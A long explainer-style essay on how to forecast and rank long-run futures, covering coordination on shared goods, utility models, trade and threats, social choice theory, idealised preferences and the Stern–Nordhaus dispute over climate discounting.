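Governments already use a version of this mechanism when they tax people to help the poor. But a commenter on Christiano's post doubted that people want extreme poverty to end, because countries seemed to coordinate on pollution and arms control but not on foreign aid. The commenter later conceded having overlooked the World Bank and the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income. Most countries miss that target, though, so the original doubt may still be partly justified.

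MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor also discuss evidential cooperation in large worlds, a stranger kind of coordination. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason alike, one being's choice to fund the shared good is evidence that the others will fund it too. Even a dictator might then fund the shared good, without a contract or tax. This works only for beings who think such evidence is a reason to act, and the three disagree about how large the effect would be.

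Whether such coordination leads to a good future depends on which goals people share. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on private projects at 1, a dollar spent on their nation at 0.01, and a dollar spent on humanity's shared good at 0.0001. If a billion compatriots each give a dollar to the nation, the nationalist values the total at 10 million. If all 10 billion people each give a dollar to humanity's shared good, the nationalist values that total at only 1 million, and so prefers to coordinate with compatriots. People might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to fill space with happy humans when other minds could flourish more with the same resources.

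### Changing the utility function

In the 2026 model, people spend much more on the shared good when it becomes cheaper. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor say that a model in which people spend fixed shares of their budgets fits present behaviour better. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they very rarely start giving away much more of their income.

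Suppose a person's utility is 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln c, where x is what they spend on themselves and c is their own contribution to the shared good. Their best choice is always to contribute 5%, or $500 out of $10,000. If coordination brings in $10 billion for every dollar they pay, the last term becomes 0.05 ln(10¹⁰c), which equals 0.05 ln c plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Everyone still contributes $500, so the shared good receives $5 trillion with or without coordination.

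This result depends on c being the person's own contribution. If c were the world's total instead, then without coordination almost everyone would leave the paying to others, and all 10 billion people together would contribute about $526. With coordination, they would again contribute $500 each. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that something valued only for one's own contribution isn't really a public good. So the fixed-share model may better describe people who want to do their part than people who want the problem solved.

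Christiano thinks that simple models of altruism fit real giving badly. He argues that if people consistently weighed the consequences of each gift, they would have to care about themselves either more than 10 million times as much as about another person, or less than 1% as much as about everyone else in the world combined. Most people instead care a lot about themselves and those close to them, but give a little to distant strangers, much as they might contribute to a local park.

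The table shows what fraction of the same $100 trillion goes to the shared good under each of five utility functions. The first and last rows are the models above, and the coefficients in the others are arbitrary. In the fourth row, people stop wanting anything for themselves after the first $400.

| Utility function | One ruler | 10 billion people, uncoordinated | 10 billion people, coordinated |
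|---|---|---|---|
| √x + 0.025y + 5×10⁻¹²g | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| √x + 0.025y + 2×10⁻¹²g | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| √x + 0.1√g | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| min(x, 400) + 5×10⁻¹²g | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln c | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first two rows differ only in how much people care about the shared good. In the second, a dollar from everyone is worth 10¹⁰ × 2×10⁻¹² = 0.02 to each person, slightly less than the 0.025 they get from private projects. So they keep all their money, and the forecast drops from $99 trillion to zero.

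Population size has the same all-or-nothing effect. With the original coefficients, coordination does nothing among four billion people, because each of them values private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor find ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. At the lower ratios, far fewer people would have to share power for coordination to make a difference.

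Spreading power can also reduce spending on the shared good. A ruler has only one person's selfish wants to satisfy, and so gives more than an uncoordinated population in the third row and more than even a coordinated one in the fourth. Coordination never reduced spending on the shared good under any of the forms that MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor tried, so the case for being able to coordinate is more robust than the case for spreading power.

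### Trade and threats

People who don't share any moral aims can still trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people have common-sense values, while a small group accepts the total view. If the majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the minority gets every other galaxy, both get almost everything they want. Such trade could make the choice between common-sense utopia and something much larger less stark, because the common-sense utopia would use so few of the resources the minority wants.

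Trade works less well between people with linear views. Suppose one person wants as much happiness as possible, another wants as much freedom as possible, and each owns a galaxy. They might design a society that is nearly ideal for both and build it in both galaxies, but each would only double what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a design that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems. Shared values don't always help. Two people who both prize worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

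*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning complete control. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects the ecologists would hardly miss. If each side values this compromise at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

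Compromises like this reflect how much power each side has rather than how many people support it or how good its aims are. Some people would refuse to bargain. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. They would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it, which is worth half as much to them as getting it for certain. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. He also notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise.

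People today don't make some of the trades that a simple model predicts. In 2008, Toby Ord suggested that donors to opposing campaigns, such as those for and against gun control, cancel out some of their gifts and send the money to a charity both sides like. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that does this. Perhaps each side overrates its own campaign, or people give partly to show which side they are on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make bargains easier to find and contracts easier to enforce, but that wouldn't help if donors mainly want to show their loyalty.

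Bargains may also depend on when people make them. Today, people whose selfish wants are nearly satisfied might give up claims to distant galaxies for little in return. Once they are extremely rich, they may care mostly about wants that have no limit, and be much harder to satisfy.

The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Bob loses resources if he agrees, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses only 2% of its value. If they count 100 times as much, its value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

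MacAskill and Moorhouse think preventing such threats could justify large sacrifices, but they doubt that a legal system could easily define which threats to ban. Coordination could make the problem worse, because a group that acts together is easier to threaten with something all its members hate. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor don't expect this to make most groups worse off overall by the groups' own standards, but it might do so for people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating good lives.

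### Who will control the resources?

A forecast based on today's preferences could also fail if the wealth ends up with different people or different kinds of mind. In his 2013 essay, Christiano argues that competition selects for patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Patient investors save more, people who care about the future may have more children, and patient political movements try to shape the institutions of the next century.

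Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 5% a year. One spends all its returns and the other reinvests them. After a century, the saving family has about $131 million, or 99% of their combined wealth. Christiano expects long-term preferences to be mostly altruistic, partly because people tend to give more public-spirited answers when they think about the far future. He guesses that, if bargaining succeeds, the resulting world would be perhaps ten times worse than his ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse.

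He thinks this kind of selection has been weak so far because animals rarely plan far ahead and people can't reliably pass on their values. Children disagree with their parents, and a foundation's new staff bring their own aims. Machines might keep their goals from one generation to the next. A commenter objected that minds built to pursue fixed long-term goals might be too inefficient to survive competition, or might arrive only after human values had changed. Christiano replied that he was between 50% and 90% confident that humanity would handle the transition.

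Patient people's share of wealth also grows slowly. After ten years, the saving family in the example has only 62% of the combined wealth, so patient people may not have gained much by the time people make the most important decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that patient people can be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology.

Differences in willingness to take risks could have a similar effect. People whose wants are nearly satisfied would rather have guaranteed resources near Earth than a claim to distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor therefore expect them to trade away most of what they own to people with linear preferences, who may or may not be altruists.

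Assadi is less confident that anyone's preferences will decide the outcome. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, and the larger groups tended to win fights over territory. In the future, competition might favour digital minds that work harder or copy themselves faster, whatever else they lose. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom explores how unchecked evolution could eliminate everything people value, though he doesn't predict that it will.

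According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination between states, or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers could each prevent an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. As an illustration, someone might put the chance of no world government at 70%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and the chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing at 50%. Multiplying these gives an evolutionary future a probability of at least 21%. Someone who wants to dismiss the possibility therefore has to be very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will exist.

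Selection could be especially strong in space. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* assumes that, other things equal, those who most want to expand will end up with the most territory. Carl Shulman replies that people who want to create happy lives could settle space almost as fast as pure expansionists and start creating those lives once the race was over. If so, selection would barely favor the expansionists. But a commenter pointed out that the race might require something one side can't accept, such as software that suffers, which would force that side to abandon its values or fall behind. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) considers it unclear whether competition or deliberate choice will determine the future.

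### What can present behaviour rule out?

Utility functions that describe a person equally well today can give very different forecasts of what that person would do with far more resources. Suppose a donor has an income of $100 million a year and gives away 6% of it. Each function in the table fits this behavior exactly. Amounts are in units of $100 million, x is what the donor spends on their present way of life, c is what they give away, and y is what they spend on a private project they never tire of.

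| Utility function | Gift from $100 million | Gift from $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 ln x + 0.06 ln c | $6 million | $6 trillion |
| 0.94 ln x + c | $6 million | Nearly $100 trillion |
| 0.94 ln x + 0.06 ln c + y | $6 million | $6 million |

Data on people with different incomes can narrow this down a little. The second function implies that donors should give away a rapidly growing share as they get richer, and billionaires' giving shows little sign of that. But selfish wants might level off only at even greater wealth. Following the same people before and after a large windfall would help, since those who become billionaires may have been less generous to begin with. Even then, any windfall today would be far too small to show what someone would do with a galaxy.

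The third function is even harder to test because y may stand for things nobody can buy yet, such as thousands of blissful copies of oneself. People have never had to choose between these and charity, so we can't infer from their past spending which they would prefer.

The 2026 model also needs a precise figure for how much people care about a shared good they have never seen. Changing the coefficient from 5×10⁻¹² to 2×10⁻¹² moved $99 trillion from the shared good to private spending. Surveys are unlikely to distinguish between these two values, since people's answers are so insensitive to scale.

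## Which preferences count, and how are they added up?

Even if researchers knew everything that anyone wants from the long-run future, they couldn't rank futures without deciding whose preferences to count, which of each person's conflicting preferences to use, and how to combine them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls these the questions of standing, measurement and aggregation in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that designers of AI systems meant to follow the values of society as a whole can't leave these questions to the system, because its answers would depend on how they had set it up. Democracies have the same problem. In the United States, for example, men voted on whether women should have the vote.

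One common reason for consulting everyone is that crowds decide better than small groups. Baum points out that this argument requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Another reason is that people deserve a say in whatever affects them, but that doesn't settle whom to ask when some of the people affected may never exist.

### Who has standing?

Most people would probably want to leave out the preferences of sadists, but someone would have to decide who counts as one, and ideas about madness and wickedness have changed a lot over time. Democracies exclude children from voting, although about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks this may not matter much as long as parents have a say, because parents care about how their children's lives go.

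Future generations are less well protected, since studies usually find that people care less about the future than about the present. The economist Stephen Marglin treated it as an axiom in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Giving future people an equal vote would leave those present members with almost no influence. Nick Bostrom thinks a spacefaring civilisation could support 10³² people, and if each of them had an equal vote, everyone alive today would together have less than one vote in 10²².

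Standing can even determine who comes to exist. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed various technologies for enhancing humans. If only present humans have standing, their wish to stay human might mean that "posthumans" never exist. If posthumans have standing too, their wish to exist would count on the other side, although nobody currently has that wish. There are also questions about whether animals and digital minds should have standing.

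### Actual preferences or idealised ones?

People can seem to want different things depending on whether researchers ask them or watch what they do. For example, someone might campaign for the environment but drive fast. Baum says it could be argued that either method measures her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the annual discount rates ran from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit a century from now counts for almost 500 times as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of this variation comes from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from how the studies measured their preferences.

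Idealised preferences are supposed to resolve such conflicts. According to ideal-advisor theories, such as the philosopher Peter Railton's, what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want them to want. This advisor has to consider the actual person's situation rather than its own. For example, a tourist's advisor who knew every street would not need a map, but would still want the tourist to carry one.

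Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends this idea to all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, was looking for a goal to give a superintelligent AI without letting its programmers impose their own morality on everyone else. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that interests Yudkowsky, Fred wants box B. The full procedure would go roughly as follows:

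1. Start with the people alive now, and work out what each would want if they knew more.
2. Work out what they would want if they could also think faster and better.
3. Give weight to who they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred, the procedure leaves out the wish to kill.
4. Model how people would influence one another as they matured together, rather than treating each person as if they were alone.
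5. Act where the resulting wishes agree, and leave options open where they don't.
6. Ask whether people would want this procedure at all, and replace it if they wouldn't.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to block an action than to require one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably advanced future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same essay, he worries that such rules could make a flawed first version of the procedure too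 hard to replace.

If people's extrapolated wishes were divided between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and the 10% gamble on the best feasible future, the procedure would presumably leave both options open, which works only if the decision can wait.

A deeper difficulty is choosing how to idealise people. Suppose Lena would accept the total view if she studied population ethics for a year and then spent a year nursing dying patients, but would come to care mostly about preventing suffering if she did the nursing first. Both versions of Lena end up knowing the same facts, and each thinks she sees things more clearly than the other. If idealised wishes are what make things valuable, no separate fact about value would show which version is right.

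Giving Lena more information may not help, since facts don't determine how much weight she should give a simple principle over a strong intuition. And a mind that could take in all the relevant facts might be so unlike hers that it would be unclear why she should defer to it.

One could instead use Lena's present views about how to reflect. But she may be torn about that too, or she may favour a bad method, such as reading only books she already agrees with. Asking which method she would choose after ideal reflection is circular. A bad method could also pass that test too easily, because someone brainwashed by a cult may be sincerely grateful for it.

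Defenders can reply that many useful concepts are vague, and that nearly every reasonable way of idealising people would reject a universe full of torture. This reply is good where the methods agree, but it helps much less with the choice between the guarantee and the gamble, where modest differences between ethical views reverse the ranking. Yudkowsky himself leaves open whether different starting definitions would lead to about the same result or to different stable ones.

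Baum doubts that idealised preferences are always better than ordinary ones. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar didn't want this before he thought about it, and considers this a case where reflection made someone's values worse. But that judgment requires some ethical standard besides Benatar's own preferences.

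### Can economists correct people's mistakes?

Economists who study irrational choices often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people may have no consistent underlying preferences to reconstruct.

In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then asked whether they would sell it for each sum. Both groups could take home the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told that you already own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so at least one of these values seems wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or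 $7.12 is too high.

A preference modeller has the same problem with the surveys about extinction, in which a reminder to consider the long term changed many people's answers. The reminder may have corrected an oversight or drawn too much attention to one consideration.

Infante and colleagues test the idea of a corrected preference with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front without making a mistake. If a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner might have to make one up, and it would be odd to call that what Joe really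 wanted.

Infante and colleagues think economists picture an "inner rational agent" trapped inside each person's faulty psychology, and that psychologists have given no reason to believe in one. Hausman replied that we can correct preferences without assuming such an agent. If a woman values her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets each one right afterwards, we can say that she would skip them if she were fully rational. This seems right for that case, and Infante and colleagues also accept some easy cases, such as people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity. But most views about the far future don't lead to regrets that we could learn from. We could also define corrected preferences as consistent ones, but there are usually several ways to make someone's preferences consistent.

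The statistician Leonard Savage first gave the usual inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox, choosing a sure $500,000 over a gamble but the riskier of two long shots. He then asked himself whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for 10-to-1 odds of winning $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he changed his answer about the long shots. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. Someone else might trust their answer about the long shots and take the gamble over the sure $500,000. If "correcting" people's preferences can make them either more or less willing to gamble, we can't use it to find out whether they really want a guaranteed utopia.

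### Three people and three futures

Suppose Ana and Ben want humanity to stay near Earth, and Cleo wants to settle every galaxy that humanity can reach. They could also share, with a quiet Earth and settlements far away. If they don't agree, they will go to war, which each of them values at 0. The table shows their utilities, with the sum and the product of each row.

| Future | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product |
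|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near Earth | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Settle everything | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Share | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 200 |

Staying near Earth wins a majority vote, beating each of the other futures by two votes to one. Settling everything has the highest total utility, because Cleo cares about it so much. Sharing wins under Nash's bargaining formula, with equal weights and war as the fallback. All three methods use the same preferences, so the preferences can't determine which method to use.

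Majority voting ignores how much people care, and with other preferences it can go in circles, as it did among the delegates in the moral parliament. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids all such problems. The conditions he used, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains them, are roughly these:

- The method works for any coherent rankings people might have.
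- If everyone ranks one future above another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- How the combined ranking orders two futures depends only on how people rank those two.
- The result is always a ranking and never a circle.

If there are at least three futures and a finite number of people, no method satisfies all five conditions. Suppose each person gives two points to their favourite future and one to their second choice. Staying near Earth then beats sharing by four points to three. If Cleo comes to prefer sharing to settling everything, staying and sharing tie at four points each, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better. The points method therefore breaks the fourth condition.

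Adding utilities avoids Arrow's result by taking into account how strongly people feel and comparing that strength between people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and that the combined ranking does too. He also assumed that the combined ranking treats two prospects as equal if everyone is indifferent between them, and ranks one higher if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. He proved that the combined ranking must then order prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

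The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and preferences have the same common-scale problem as ethical theories. If we halve Cleo's utilities, they describe her preferences equally well, but sharing then has the highest sum. If we divide them by four instead, staying near Earth does. Harsanyi's argument also assumes that people agree about probabilities. Ana might favour settling space because she is sure it will spread her religion, and Ben because he is sure it will end that religion. At least one of them would be badly mistaken, so their agreement is a weak reason to settle space.

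Some people's preferences are hard to add up. Baum describes people with "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. If Ana thinks humanity must never leave Earth and Cleo thinks it must never abandon the stars, each may report an infinitely strong preference, and the sum is then undefined. Limiting everyone to finite numbers would produce an answer, but it would misrepresent what both of them believe.

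Nash's formula doesn't need a common scale for people either, but its result again depends on what would happen without a deal. If Ana and Ben could get 5.5 each by acting without Cleo, both would reject sharing, and staying near Earth would be the only option better for all three than no deal. If Cleo were powerful enough to get 15 without a deal while Ana and Ben got 0.5 each, settling everything would be the only option better for all three. The formula therefore favors whoever can do best without the others, which may help with forecasting but makes it a poor guide to what is good.

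### Choosing who will exist and what they will want

Cleo could also win the vote by making two copies of herself, which would make it three votes for settling everything and two against. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists many ways people could change a society's combined values without changing the rules for combining them. They could kill their opponents, forcibly assimilate them, encourage births in one group and sterilise another, or copy digital minds that agree with them.

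If an AI system follows the values of everyone alive, a country that loses the race to build it could still control it by killing everyone in the country that won. Something similar has already happened without AI. Baum argues that many Indigenous peoples value future generations and other species more than most people do, and that genocide has left fewer people alive who hold these values. Those deaths would affect the results of a survey of everyone living today, but the results wouldn't show this.

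Preferences can also change within a person's lifetime. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what a person can get, as when someone who has always been poor stops wanting things they could never afford. An engineered preference is one that somebody deliberately gave the person who has it. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug and supplying it every morning for free. That person would have a strong new desire each day and would always satisfy it, but few people would think the person's life had improved.

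It doesn't matter for forecasting where preferences came from. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of what is good can discount engineered ones, because they mostly reflect what the engineer wanted. Engineered preferences are the biggest problem for anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences is what makes a future good.

Suppose people today could bring about one of four futures. In the ambitious future, people want knowledge, adventure and great art, and get most of what they want. In the contented future, someone has designed people to want only food, rest and simple work. In the simple future, many more minds each want just one trivial thing. The fourth is extinction. The figures are invented, and each person counts once.

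| Future | People | Wants satisfied | Total satisfied | Total frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 100 billion | 80% | 80 billion | 20 billion |
| Contented | 100 billion | 100% | 100 billion | 0 |
| Simple | 10 trillion | 100% | 10 trillion | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If the aim is to satisfy as many wants as possible, the simple future is by far the best. If the aim is to satisfy the largest share of each person's wants, the contented and simple futures tie. If the aim is to leave as few wants as possible frustrated, extinction ties with both. None of these rules favours the ambitious future, which most readers would probably choose.

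If the ambitious people got extra weight because they want more things, or want them more strongly, a designer could raise a future's score by giving its inhabitants stronger cravings. The designer could addict them all to a drug, as in Parfit's example, so long as there was enough of it for everyone.

Asking the inhabitants doesn't settle the question either, because each group would choose its own future. The ambitious people might be horrified at the thought of becoming contented, and the contented people might find the ambitious future exhausting and pointless. Only one of the two groups will ever exist, and nobody in the other will be disappointed, because people who never exist don't want anything.

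"Satisfy future people's preferences" is therefore an incomplete instruction. It can be clear advice when the same people will exist with the same wants whatever we do. But over thousands of years, almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually hardly anyone who would exist under one option would exist under another. To compare satisfied wants across different populations, anyone modelling preferences has to choose between totals, averages and other formulas, just as population ethicists do. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle that choice, because it assumes a fixed set of people.

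### Whose wants could settle it?

One reply is to count only the wishes of people alive now, including their wishes for their descendants. This fixes the list of people, so the four futures can have a definite ranking. Yudkowsky's procedure also begins with people now living. He values the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" to come, but thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to us because we will create or become the minds that reconsider them. He also expects the procedure to account for moral growth, and so to identify practices that seem normal to us but would horrify us if we understood them better.

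This is probably the most workable reply, but it gives people alive today a lot of authority because of when they were born. Under the same rule, people in 1700 could have decided what the twenty-first century should be like, and few of them would have wanted women to vote. The answer can also change over time. If 60% of today's adults want to stay near Earth, and 60% of their children grow up wanting to settle other galaxies, the right decision depends on when someone makes it. Baum mainly worries that present people might use up resources and leave later generations with the damage. Whether they would depends on how much they care about their descendants, and the discount rates he cites don't give a stable measure of that.

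Some reformers have proposed that governments appoint representatives for future people, and Baum discusses such proxies as a way to measure preferences that nobody can observe. These representatives could do a lot to serve preferences that future people will have whatever we decide, such as wanting clean air and fertile soil. But a representative choosing between the ambitious and contented futures would first have to decide which of the two populations to represent.

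Another reply is to count a preference only if it developed under acceptable conditions. A person might need accurate information, some experience of the alternatives, and the freedom to change their mind, and nobody should have shaped their wants to exploit them. This would explain what is wrong with designing contented servants. It would also let us discount an adaptive preference without ignoring the person who has it, since we could ask what they would want if their options had been better.

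But deciding which conditions are acceptable takes an ethical judgement. Parents, teachers and philosophers influence what people want, and Baum regards ethics education as a good way to change people's values. He considers three standards for telling good influence from bad: whether society's existing way of making decisions supports it, whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether an independent ethical theory approves of it. All three still require ethical judgement. If every living adult has standing and nobody else does, killing people is neutral by the second standard, because the dead no longer have standing, so condemning it requires another reason. Baum concludes that the standard for good influence can't come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those values are.

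Newly created minds are a harder case. We can compare what a brainwashed adult wants with what they wanted before, but a mind that has been content since its first moment has no earlier preferences that could have been distorted. We could require that it be able to question and change its wants, but its designer could have made it uninterested in doing so.

Combining present people's wishes with conditions on how preferences develop might work better than using either alone. People alive now could insist that later generations have the information and freedom to work out their own aims, and otherwise leave decisions to them. That would rule out the contented future if its inhabitants couldn't reconsider what they want. But two free societies could still want very different things, and each would prefer its own future to the other's. This approach also assumes that present people care more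 about their descendants' freedom than about preserving their own values, which may not be true.

### Are preferences the right thing to count?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong place to start. They criticise the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or of humanity as a whole, but most of their objections also apply to ranking futures by what people want.

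Some say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to make a choice. Two people might both prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to the 10% gamble, one because she thinks happiness has diminishing value and the other because he thinks nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent. A survey would record the same answer for both. But if everyone freely agreed to the gamble, only his objection would disappear. Someone who knew only their preferences couldn't have predicted this.

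Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational person needs a single utility function. Someone may have no settled way to weigh freedom against happiness, and a researcher who assigns a number to every future will hide that. Researchers also can't read values directly from behaviour, because what choices show about a person's aims depends on how rational the person is. In principle, the same behaviour could come from someone who pursues happiness fairly well or from someone who pursues misery very badly. The choices alone don't rule out the second explanation, though nobody believes it.

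They would rather have everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards for it. The standards would depend on the system's role, so a general-purpose assistant would have to behave as a good assistant should instead of maximising anyone's utility. Different systems could serve different ends, and people wouldn't have to agree on one ranking of everything.

A similar agreement about the long-run future might forbid designing minds for servitude or taking irreversible steps without wide consent. Ana, Ben and Cleo could accept such rules for different reasons, without working out how much each of them cares about galaxies. But somebody would still have to decide who has a stake, and people who don't yet exist can't negotiate. The rules would also permit many futures without ranking them. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how good the future will be, though it matters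 less for deciding only what the present generation may do.

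## What did the dispute over climate discounting show?

When governments decide how much to spend on preventing climate change, they have to weigh what people want now against the lives of people in the distant future, because most of the costs come early and most of the benefits come decades or centuries later. Economists convert later benefits into today's money with a social discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Whether to base that rate on ethics or on how people behave in markets is the longest-running real dispute between the two approaches, and economists have argued about it for over thirty years.

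The argument became famous in 2006 with the Stern Review, a report by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Most other economists who had modelled the problem preferred to start with small cuts and increase them over time. One of them, William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, found in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that Stern's conclusions depended on a near-zero rate of time discounting combined with a particular utility function.

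### The Ramsey rule

Both men used a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

- ***r*** is the discount rate on consumption, meaning goods and services measured in money.
- ***δ*** is the rate of pure time preference, or how fast wellbeing loses weight just because it comes later.
- ***η*** measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
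- ***g*** is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

Suppose society invests a dollar this year, instead of consuming it, to benefit people next year. Those people will be richer by *g*, so each extra dollar does less for them, by about *ηg*. Their wellbeing also counts for less, by *δ*. The investment therefore has to return at least *δ* + *ηg* to be worth making.

Stern set *δ* at 0.1%, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He included the 0.1% only to account for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus used roughly 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. But Greaves lists Nordhaus's rate as 5% in *Discounting for climate change*, and Kelleher (2017) lists it as roughly 6% in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*.

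At a discount rate of 1.4%, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today. At 5.5%, it is worth about $4,700. The table shows the effect of replacing a single figure in one calculation with the corresponding figure from the other.

| Figures used | Discount rate | $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's *g* | 2.1% | $125,000 |
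| Stern's, with Nordhaus's *η* | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's *δ* | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's *δ* | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus's | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates, though it got most of the attention. Someone could agree with Stern that every generation counts equally and still value the damage at only $18,000 if they expect future people to be much richer and think extra money does little for the rich.

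So *η* is also partly an ethical parameter. People who care more about inequality usually want a higher *η*, which makes them discount the future more as long as the economy grows. If people were getting poorer, a higher *η* would make them discount it less. With *δ* at 0.1%, *η* at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate is −1.9%, and the damage is worth about $6.8 million today.

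In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2007) reduced the dispute to whether it is worth giving up 1% of the world's income now to prevent a 5% loss in a century. On Stern's figures, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. With growth of 2% and a discount rate of 6%, which Weitzman thought most economists would find reasonable, the benefit is about a tenth of the cost.

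Stern's team replied in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) that their case rested mainly on a detailed study of physical impacts, such as floods and extreme weather, and much less on simple models of the whole economy. Weitzman found Stern's discount rate unconvincing, but thought that a small chance of catastrophe might justify some of the same policies as a form of insurance.

### Should ethics set the rate?

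Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive because he used ethical arguments to choose the parameters. He held that any future generation that exists has the same claim on our attention as the present one. The intuition, as Greaves explains it, is that curing someone's headache is equally valuable whichever year it happens in.

She also argues from an imagined case. Suppose a woman called Sarah would have a wellbeing of 100 if she lived now and 110 if she lived a century later, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is better for her and worse for nobody. But if *δ* is 1.5%, a wellbeing of 110 in a century counts for only about 25 today, so the discounter has to say that the world is better if Sarah lives now, even though that life is worse for her.

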